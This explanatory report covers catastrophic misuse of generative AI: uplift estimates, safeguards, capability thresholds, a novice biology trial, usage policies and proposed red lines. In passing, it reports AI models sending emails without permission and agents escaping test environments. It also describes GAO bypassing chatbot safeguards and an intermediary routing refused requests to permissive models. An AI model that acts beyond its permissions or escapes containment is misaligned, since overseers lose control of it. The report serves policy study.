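# Preventing catastrophic misuse of generative AI: monitoring, secure development standards and agreed red lines

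## What catastrophic misuse is and where it can be stopped

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. The chief concerns are biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code and other material on request, has made all three more pressing because much of the knowledge that makes a system useful to a virologist or a network engineer would also be useful to an attacker. Specialists call such knowledge dual-use.

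Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already had. How much uplift models give attackers in practice is still uncertain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, record that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not exclude that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also find it difficult to say how much the need for physical materials still holds novices back. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, checking who its users are or closing their accounts.

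### What counts as catastrophic misuse

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and notes that people will disagree about what is harmful. That disagreement mostly disappears when the harm is catastrophic, but intent is still hard to prove. In September 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts but said it could not assert that the scientists meant harm (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). The scientists might have used the same information to develop a vaccine. A safeguard that waited for proof of intent would act late or never, so in practice it has to rely on what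 a person asks for and who is asking.

Catastrophic misuse differs in scale from everyday abuse such as fraud and harassment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps that criminals designed to defraud users, which is deliberate and harmful but nowhere near catastrophic. Much the same tools catch both kinds of misuse, but fewer failures are tolerable when the harm could be catastrophic. A fraud filter that misses one attempt in ten is still well worth having, whereas one miss may be too many if the result is an epidemic.

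Accidents don't count as catastrophic misuse, however much damage they do. If an engineer installs faulty code that a model wrote and it knocks out a hospital's records, patients may die, but nobody intended to harm them. Bengio and colleagues class flawed code, fabricated information and misleading advice as malfunctions, separately from malicious use.

An AI system can also act against the wishes of the person operating it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 noted rare instances in which the model sent emails without human permission, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing*. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, have also broken out of test environments (see the section on protecting the model). Misuse, by contrast, starts with a person's request. The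 same risk report found that in certain computer-use settings the model gave small amounts of help to efforts toward chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

*Addressing Misuse*, an online outline of one set of countermeasures, counts harm as misuse only if a user causes it "against the developer's wishes". Under this definition, a government that built a model for its own weapons programme would not be misusing it. This report's broader definition covers that government, but most safeguards would not stop it because they depend on a developer that wants to stop the user.

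### Who controls a model at each stage

A generative model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

To make a model, a developer first gathers an immense number of examples from across the internet and cleans them, and can remove texts that contain dangerous knowledge at this point. In the next stage, pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights whenever it makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few developers can do it. Some of them own their chips, while others rent from cloud providers, the companies that run data centres for hire, which gives those providers some say over who trains what.

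Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but no particular tendency to refuse requests. The developer adds that tendency in post-training, by rewarding some outputs and penalising others until the model answers most questions and refuses a few. Like the model's other learned behaviour, this tendency is stored in the weights, so someone who has the weights can remove it with further training.

The developer then builds a product around the model. For example, ChatGPT is a product, and GPT-5 is one of the models behind it. At this stage, the developer can add a classifier, a model that labels requests or answers as permitted or prohibited, and block or flag whatever it labels prohibited. Because the classifier is separate from the main model's weights, the developer can improve it without retraining the main model, but it covers only the people and machines that use the model through the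 product.

How much control the developer keeps after that depends on how it releases the model. Most leading developers keep the weights on servers they own or rent and let users reach the model over the internet, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests. The developer can record requests, tighten a filter overnight and cut off a customer. It has less information when people use the model through another company's service, because it may know only that company and not the person typing.

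The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers and smaller firms benefit greatly from these releases. But the developer cannot recall the weights, users can run the model unmonitored, and its safeguards are easier to remove. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports an assessment in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, which means companies cannot block access to them by banning accounts.

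Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights are kept private. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

### Where to intervene, and what it costs

Anderljung and Hazell break misuse into a sequence they call the Misuse Chain. Someone first acquires the necessary capabilities, some from AI and some from elsewhere. The misuse then does harm by some route, and afterwards other people react. Each link offers a place to act:

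- Limiting the capability, or access to it, covers what a developer trains into a model, who may use it and for what, as well as the supply of computing power and of physical ingredients.
- Preventing the harm means stopping a misuse that is already under way from reaching its victims, for example by screening out fraudulent messages or repairing the software flaw an attacker hopes to exploit.
- Responding afterwards takes in punishment, compensation and changes to the rules.

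Societies mostly rely on the later links because more of the facts are known by then. A chatbot's developer often cannot tell whether a question about the best way into a computer network comes from a criminal or from the person paid to defend it. Limits on capability are therefore blunter. Anderljung and Hazell think them warranted when later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is large, and there is a way to restrict the misuse without restricting much else. Catastrophic misuse meets the first two conditions almost by definition, since nobody can compensate the victims of an epidemic after the fact. Most of the practical difficulty lies in meeting the third.

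They name that difficulty the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. Two ratios express it.

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a legitimate use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught legitimate use)

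Multiplying the ratios gives the harm a measure prevents divided by the value it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the measure. The paper's text defines the second ratio upside down, but its equation fits the rest of its argument. The formula leaves out the cost of building and running the safeguard.

Suppose a model receives a million legitimate requests and ten malicious ones, and a filter blocks nine of the ten along with 1% of the legitimate requests. The filter has stopped nine misuses but also blocked 10,000 legitimate requests. It is worth using only if the average misuse does more than about 1,100 times as much harm as the average legitimate request does good. Petty fraud might well fall below that threshold. A real chance of mass casualties would easily exceed it, and would justify a much less accurate filter. Some filters are much less accurate. Anderljung and Hazell cite a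 detector from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that correctly flagged 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, a ratio of just under three.

The formula is more useful for organising an argument than for settling one, because for catastrophic misuse both the number of attempts and the harm of each are guesses, and the paper leaves empirical estimates to future research. The downside of restricting models is easier to see. Anthropic's newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, restrict "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries", CBS News reports, and those affected include biologists working on vaccines.

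### One attacker, from first question to last

A small group that wants to cause mass casualties might have money and patience but lack expertise. It could open an account with a commercial chatbot and start asking it questions.

Trained refusals and classifiers are the first safeguards against catastrophic misuse. They stop much of it, but MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that in covert tests in spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, bypassed the safeguards of four widely used chatbots and obtained usable attack information from each in under 12 hours. It also reports that GAO accepted that the trials were too few for statistical significance.

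Monitoring is the next obstacle. The developer looks for suspicious patterns of use, passes them to human reviewers and, in serious cases, calls the police. All three steps were taken in Florida in September 2026, when a user allegedly wrote to Claude about attacking a sheriff's office. Automated systems flagged the conversation, reviewers contacted law enforcement and deputies detained the user, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’*. A threat in plain words is an easy case, and the imagined group would be more careful. Monitoring can also catch misuse too late. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to develop missile guidance software, but it had evidence that the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline and without Claude, so the ban did not take that toolkit away.

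If the developer also bans the imagined group, access control determines whether the group can return under another name and whether it could ever have used the model's most dangerous abilities. A developer can check identities, or offer tiered access, in which verified users receive capabilities that the public does not. It can also withhold a model from the public. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown security flaws.

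No developer controls access to its rivals' models. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that, in one of the five biological cases, an intermediary platform redirected requests Claude had rejected to other companies' more permissive models, and the platform's operator later regained access with new identities. Agreements between companies to set minimum safeguards and warn one another about banned users are meant to address this problem.

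The group might instead try to steal the model's weights, which would let it use the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Security guards against this, and specialists grade it in levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it is meant to stop. Cloud providers share responsibility for security when the weights are stored on their machines. They can also vet the customers who rent their chips. Anderljung and Hazell point out that many providers probably already screen customers to comply with US trade restrictions, and could extend these checks to likely misusers.

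If a sufficiently capable open-weight model exists, the group does not need to steal anything, and only a decision not to release the model could have stopped it at this point. Developers make that decision under a safety framework, a published policy stating what they will do when a model reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. External evaluators can test the model or check the developer's practices. National AI security institutes, such as the UK's, do some of this testing for governments.

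A group with a design for a biological or chemical weapon still needs ingredients and equipment to make it, and the companies that sell them can screen orders and report suspicious ones. Anderljung and Hazell think that for toxins, these measures probably matter more than any restriction on the AI. People planning a cyberattack usually need to buy little that a supplier could refuse to sell, so defenders depend more on finding and fixing weak points before anyone uses them.

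The law applies at every stage. Criminal law can punish the group for an attempt, even an incompetent one. Legislatures can require developers to test and secure their models and report incidents. Standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe good practice in enough detail for a statute or contract to refer to it. Most of these practices were still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues surveyed them, using evidence up to December 2025, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some of them legal requirements.

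A national law applies only within that country, and the group can move to a country with weaker rules or use a model from one. The remaining option is agreement between states, including on red lines, which are uses of AI or behaviours of AI systems that are prohibited whatever their benefits. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists cyberattacks and assistance in producing weapons among the capabilities for which existing initiatives seek preventive safeguards and constraints.

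## Deciding when a model needs protection

Safeguards cost money and hinder legitimate users, so a developer has to decide which models need them. The developer usually identifies who might misuse the model and what harm they could do, works out what stops those people now, tests whether the model removes that obstacle, sets a capability threshold, and leaves a safety margin because the tests are imperfect.

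*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of guidance AI 800-1 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives developers seven objectives: identify potential misuse risk, plan to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose how they manage the risk. Identifying, planning and measuring help developers decide whether a model needs protection, and the other four objectives carry out that decision.

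AI 800-1 is voluntary and appears never to have got past the draft stage. NIST accepted comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. By then, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the draft's legal bases. NIST has since turned to other documents in the series, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. Developers can still use AI 800-1 as a checklist.

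### Naming the actor and the obstacle

NIST recommends that developers write threat profiles before they train a model. A threat profile describes the attacker, the malicious task the model would help with, how the attacker would use the model and how harm would follow. "Terrorists use AI to make a weapon" is too vague to test. If the profile specifies the attackers' training, time and money, the developer knows whom to recruit for a trial and how long to give them.

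For chemical and biological weapons, NIST suggests three types of non-state attacker: a lone actor or small group with little expertise, an individual with advanced scientific training, and an organised violent group with some funding and perhaps access to facilities. States, which it treats separately, often already have expert scientists and specialised laboratories, so a chatbot probably adds less to their capabilities.

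NIST sorts the obstacles into technical, operational and motivational barriers. Technical barriers include the hands-on skill that written instructions convey poorly. Operational barriers include equipment, money and suppliers' checks on customers. A model can give advice about these but cannot supply a laboratory. Motivational barriers include the belief that the project is too difficult, so a model could add to the danger just by making a complicated process look manageable.

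Suppose a group must get past three barriers and has a one-in-ten chance at each, so it succeeds one time in a thousand. A model that raised its chance at the technical barrier to five in ten would raise its overall chance to five in a thousand. That is a fivefold uplift, even though the group would still fail 995 times in 1,000. The model would add nothing if one of the other barriers were impassable, and little for an expert who already gets past the technical barrier nine times in ten.

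Developers need to estimate the uplift a model gives malicious actors and the extra risk that results, which NIST calls the marginal risk. Developers can assess the model's capabilities, but governments hold much of the information about malicious actors and what they are attempting, and NIST advises the two to work together.

### What different tests can show

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions, often multiple-choice, which a developer can run by the thousand. NIST recommends them mainly for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that fails questions much easier than the real task is unlikely to help much with that task. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because an attacker needs more than right answers. Leading models now match or beat human experts on many of these tests, so the tests provide little of the reassurance they once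 did.

A developer can also compare a new model with an older one that has been through a more demanding trial. If the new model scores clearly lower on related questions, its risk is probably no greater than the older one's. This helps developers of small models, but not developers of new flagship models, which will normally score higher.

Task tests come closer to real use because the model has to produce something, such as a complete laboratory procedure. Specialists mark the output against a rubric, but a novice may not be able to follow it. The marks also depend on how hard the testers try. NIST mentions pilot studies by the US and UK AI safety institutes in which models did better on DNA and protein tasks once they had suitable software tools. A poor result may only mean that the testers left out a tool an attacker would have used.

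Tests can be much more realistic in cybersecurity, because attacking a simulated network takes much the same actions as attacking a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated corporate network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs. A later version did so in 6 of 10, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

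Ten runs each are too few to establish that the later version is better. If the two were equally good, the later one would still come out ahead by that much nearly one time in five. The three successes do prove that the model could complete the attack, and an attacker can run it repeatedly. If each run independently has a three in ten chance of success, ten runs give a 97% chance of at least one success. The test's main weakness is that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the results do not show how the model would do against a well-guarded target.

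In biology, the only way to learn whether a model helps people do laboratory work is to have people try that work in a laboratory. NIST uses the term "uplift study" for an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who don't. It considers laboratory uplift studies the most comprehensive evidence of this kind, but also the most expensive.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

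*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group (76 people) could use the internet but no AI. The other group (77 people) could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

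Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. Staff gave the participants goals but no procedures, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, completion of the three core tasks.

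In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates practically equal, and two more would have reversed the headline result, making the AI group's rate about 1.2 times the internet group's.

The trial also could not easily have detected a real effect. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed 13 successes to reach significance at the 5% level on the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used. That is about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, so a model that doubled a novice's chances would probably have gone unnoticed. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for far more successes, roughly 14 people (18.8%) without AI and 31 (40.4%) with it.

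The result can't rule out a large effect either. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the unaided rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. For every five people who succeed unaided, the data are compatible with about one to 13 succeeding with AI. The trial therefore doesn't prove that chatbots help or that they don't.

The separate tasks produced more successes, so their results are more informative. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the main results, they fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that people with AI succeeded at 1.42 times the unaided rate on a "typical" task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and at 1.32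 times the unaided rate on the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). The best guess is a modest benefit, but both intervals include no benefit.

The participants' experience is consistent with the models having helped modestly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because a video of someone handling cells can show things that correct text does not convey. The AI group's opinion of the models declined over the eight weeks, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

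These figures do not transfer directly to attackers. The novices worked in a laboratory that was already equipped, which spared them some of the hardest obstacles, and none of them had to combine the tasks into one project. On the other hand, a committed group would have more than eight weeks and could work as a team. The models date from mid-2025, and all are older than Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

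### From uplift to expected harm

An uplift of 1.4 is neither alarming nor reassuring until someone says what it multiplies. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method from cybersecurity that splits risk into how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does. Adapted to the harm that a model adds, it gives:

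Extra expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an unaided attempt succeeds × (uplift − 1) × harm per success

Suppose there are two serious attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success without AI, and a success kills 10,000 people. The expected toll without AI is then 20 deaths a year, and an uplift of 1.4 adds eight more. The uplift is roughly Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task, and the other inputs are invented. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

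| Input | Low | Central | High | Extra expected deaths per year, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 0.8 to 80 |
| Chance of unaided success | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.8 to 80 |
| Uplift | 0.74 | 1.4 | 2.62 | −5 to 32 |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 10,000 | 10 million | 0.08 to 8,000 |

The number of deaths per success affects the answer most because it has by far the widest range. An attack with a toxin harms the people it reaches, whereas a transmissible disease could spread around the world. Uplift, the only input that anyone has measured in an experiment, affects the answer much less. It still matters because it alone determines whether the model adds any harm, and because increasing it raises the extra harm more than proportionally. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the extra harm, but doubling the uplift from 1.4 to 2.8 multiplies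 it by 4.5.

The formula also assumes that the model leaves the number of attempts unchanged. If the model led a third group to try each year, the extra toll would rise from eight to 22. Jackson and colleagues point out that such simple risk models also often treat inputs as independent when they are not. For example, the groups most likely to succeed may also choose the most destructive weapon.

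The calculation is more useful for ranking threats than for estimating expected deaths when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. It justifies spending most of the testing budget on transmissible agents. But a developer could not use it to determine whether a model stays below a limit of, say, ten expected deaths a year, because reasonable people could choose inputs that give less than one death or several thousand.

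### The thresholds companies use

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the first draft of AI 800-1, NIST recommended that developers set a risk threshold for each threat profile. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in comments on that draft published under the same title, advised against basing release decisions on comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds. They wanted the guidance to allow for capability thresholds as well. In the second draft, NIST asks developers to match safeguards to expected capabilities, which is close to what Schuett, Williams and colleagues proposed.

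Anthropic and OpenAI both use capability thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, which correspond to threat models in its *Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical levels. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so these definitions may change.

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do |
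|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use non-novel chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help moderately resourced attackers, such as expert-backed teams, to obtain and use novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
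| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a high-level goal alone |

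In OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds, the lower level covers novices and known weapons, and the higher level covers more capable people and new weapons. OpenAI measures uplift against the tools of 2021, whereas NIST recommends a baseline that takes account of existing AI models. If the baseline moves with each new model, a series of small increases could add up to a large uplift without any model crossing the threshold. Anthropic addresses this by also estimating the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own.

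Anthropic protects Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with the stronger of its two sets of safeguards against misuse for non-novel weapons. These include real-time classifiers and controls against theft of the weights. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold for helping well-resourced actors make novel weapons. Even so, it rated the remaining risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from non-novel ones as "very low but not negligible". The higher rating for novel weapons is understandable, because Anthropic's main measure against that threat at the time was to keep testing.

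Deciding whether a model needs protection became harder in June 2026. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both statements can be true because CB-2 also requires the weapon to be novel and extraordinarily destructive, but the conclusion depends heavily on those two conditions.

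In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to launch with High safeguards for cybersecurity. About seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model, also for cybersecurity, and restricted access to the model's full cyber abilities.

The simplest way to leave a margin for error is to apply the stronger safeguards as soon as the developer can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI did this when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. NIST defines the margin of safety as the buffer between the risk a developer measures before release and the risk the model presents in use. The risk in use can be higher because attackers may have more time than the testers did, and users may find tools nobody thought to test. When results conflict, NIST advises developers to err on the side of caution.

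A developer could also plan for the top of an interval instead of the middle. In the invented example, replacing an uplift of 1.4 with 2.62 raises the number of extra deaths from eight to 32 a year, a fourfold margin. That margin covers only the uncertainty from having few participants. A newer model or more practised users could push the true figure above the interval, and there is no formula for calculating by how much. The precautionary rule is cruder but safer, provided the developer is honest about what it cannot rule out.

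### Who judges, and who bears the cost

That proviso points to the most obvious objection to the procedure, which is that companies assess their own models. Anthropic, which sells Mythos 5, wrote the definition of CB-2, tested the model and decided that it did not meet it. NIST's drafts do little to change this. The first let each organisation decide what level of risk was unacceptable, and the second still refers to risk levels "acceptable to the organization".

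The usual argument for letting developers decide when a model needs protection is that they know their models best. A published threshold also gives outsiders a standard for judging a decision. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers should also validate their evaluations, explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's network tests show that a government body can measure a dangerous ability for itself.

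Independence is hard to achieve, however. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of the two funders of Hong and colleagues' trial. Both funders had a representative on the advisory board, although neither had authority over the design. An independent judge would also have to rely on the same limited evidence. Jackson and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but experts have not agreed on what those are.

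The objection is strongest against the last step, in which someone interprets mixed results after seeing them. Medical researchers partly address this problem by committing in advance to what they will measure and how they will analyse it, as Hong and colleagues did. A developer could likewise publish, before testing, which results would trigger which safeguards, and let an external evaluator apply those rules. The company might still not keep to its own framework, which is a separate problem (see the section on agreements between companies).

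Scientists object that safeguards that apply whenever a developer can't rule out danger hinder biologists and chemists first, and that the harm to their work is certain while the benefit is speculative. NIST partly agrees, warning that removing biological texts from training data may impede legitimate research and still fail to remove the dangerous ability. Schuett and colleagues thought in 2024 that few models, if any, posed serious risks, and feared that vague definitions would make companies overcautious.

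A model that crosses a threshold can still answer some questions about viruses. NIST divides capabilities into those with hardly any legitimate use, those with great value and great potential for harm, and those with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. Developers can block the few requests that have almost no innocent purpose and vary access to the rest by user. Anthropic, for example, already vets some customers by hand before exempting them from its classifiers. NIST expects basic restrictions and identity checks to deal with many chemical and biological risks, because they keep out unsophisticated actors.

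Whether a safeguard is worth having depends partly on how much research the remaining restrictions prevent, which is unknown. With the central figures in the invented example, a safeguard that removed all the extra risk would save eight lives a year. If it also delayed a treatment that would have saved 100 people, it would do more harm than good. But if a successful attack could kill ten million people, the same safeguard would be worth having even if it caused several such delays. Precaution is therefore much easier to defend for transmissible agents than for chemistry in general, and a developer that applies one threshold to both will probably be too strict on chemistry or too lenient on transmissible agents.

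## Writing a prohibition that can be applied

Almost everyone would agree to "no help with biological weapons", but an employee reviewing a flagged account would struggle to apply it because it doesn't specify who must not help, what counts as help, or what should happen to a person who asks. Existing prohibitions vary greatly in how clearly they specify these things.

### Uses, behaviours and thresholds

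A red line can prohibit a use, meaning something people may not do with AI even if the system is able to do it, or a behaviour, meaning something the system must never do even if a user asks. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, gives an example of a behavioural rule: systems must refuse all requests for help with biological weapons.

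A user can break one of these rules while the model follows the other, and the reverse can also happen. Someone who asks for a weapon design and is refused has attempted a prohibited use, but the model has behaved as it should. If a student asks an ordinary question about a disease and the model adds dangerous detail, only the model has broken its rule.

Developers often have rules for users and separate rules for how their models behave. In a statement to the human rights organisation Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) described restrictions that "apply to users and deployments" and separate standards for model behaviour. The behavioural rules tend to be broader. Klyman (2024) points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that many developers train their models to be polite but don't forbid users from generating rude text.

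A capability threshold, by contrast, triggers stronger safeguards but doesn't prohibit anything. Crossing one doesn't mean that anyone has misused the model, and misuse can also happen with models far below it.

### What current prohibitions cover

Klyman compared the usage policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, but only seven explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. Those seven came from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Stability AI and the research institute AI2. Google's was not among them. All 30 policies banned illegal content, which would cover a good deal of work on weapons, so the count somewhat understates the protection. But a general ban on illegal content gives a reviewer little help with a borderline request.

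Twelve of the 30 developers released the weights of their main models. They usually put their restrictions in a licence, but Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, so a court might not enforce the licence.

The policies have since become more specific about weapons, at least at Anthropic. Its *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. One clause prohibits designing, producing, acquiring or deploying biological weapons, among other acts, and a separate clause prohibits modifying biological agents to "adjust or optimize" traits such as lethality. In the version ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded in April, the ban on modifications applied to weapons and their precursors. It now applies to the agents themselves, so a reviewer no longer has to show that the user was making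 a weapon.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, use one line to ban "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). A short ban gives users fewer gaps between listed acts to exploit, but it leaves more to whoever interprets it. OpenAI also requires platforms to get approval before reselling direct access to its models. That could help against intermediaries like the one that took requests Claude had rejected and passed them to more permissive models.

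Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves whether someone has broken their rules, and neither needs much proof. Anthropic may limit or end a user's access if it suspects a violation. OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect someone, though users can appeal. Outsiders also struggle to check whether the prohibitions work. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic bans attempts to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation, so independent researchers who test whether a model refuses weapons requests risk losing their accounts.

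Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is a legally binding list of prohibited practices. For most of them, it bans "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of an AI system, so it applies to sellers as well as users. The OECD essay's summary of the list includes subliminal manipulation, public social scoring and certain kinds of real-time biometric identification. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 add AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). None of these bans concerns weapons, so a regulator worried about catastrophic misuse has to rely on other parts of the Act (see the section on legal duties).

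The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the most direct statement about weapons, but it is not binding. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI scientists, and proposes that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". This makes uplift itself the test, but the statement gives neither a baseline nor a figure for "substantially". Because the wording mentions only design, it may not cover help with laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues measured in their trial. The statement also says that AI systems should not violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, but those treaties bind states rather than AI systems.

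Their line on cyberattacks is different again because, read literally, it forbids an ability, whether or not anyone uses it. They wrote that no system should be *able* to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent ...". Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network from start to finish, so developers have probably crossed this line or come close to it. Safeguards around such models don't satisfy this wording, because the ability is still there.

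### A rule against help with biological weapons

The illustrative rule below borrows from Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies but includes more of what a reviewer would need.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | Every user, including people who reach the model through another company's product, and the company that runs that product. The developer must also train the model to refuse. |
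| Which acts does it cover? | Using the model to design, make, obtain or deploy a biological weapon, or to make a biological agent more harmful or harder to detect or treat. Users may still ask for explanations at the level of a general textbook. |
| What evidence shows a breach? | For a refusal, the content of the request is enough. For a ban, there must be a stated aim or a pattern of requests that a reviewer with biological training cannot plausibly explain as innocent. |
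| Who decides? | Software may refuse a request. Only a person may close an account, and a different person hears any appeal. |
| What follows? | Refusal, then suspension while the reviewer asks for an explanation, then a ban. The developer alerts the authorities if it has reason to think someone is preparing an attack. |

Heavier penalties require stronger evidence because most of the people a filter stops are innocent. In the earlier example, the filter blocked nine malicious requests and 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one blocked request in 1,000 was malicious. Those odds can justify refusing a request when missing a malicious one might lead to an epidemic, but they can't justify closing 10,000 accounts. Anthropic makes the same distinction, noting that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

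Nothing in the rule requires proof of intent, but a ban does require more than one odd question.

#### The vaccine researcher

Anthropic's phrase "adjust or optimize" covers changes that make a virus less dangerous as well as those that make it more so. Read literally, it prohibits weakening a virus to make a vaccine against it. Anthropic surely does not intend this, and its reviewers would presumably allow the work, but a classifier built from the literal text might block it. The illustrative rule covers only changes that make an agent more harmful or harder to counter, so it does not prohibit most vaccine work.

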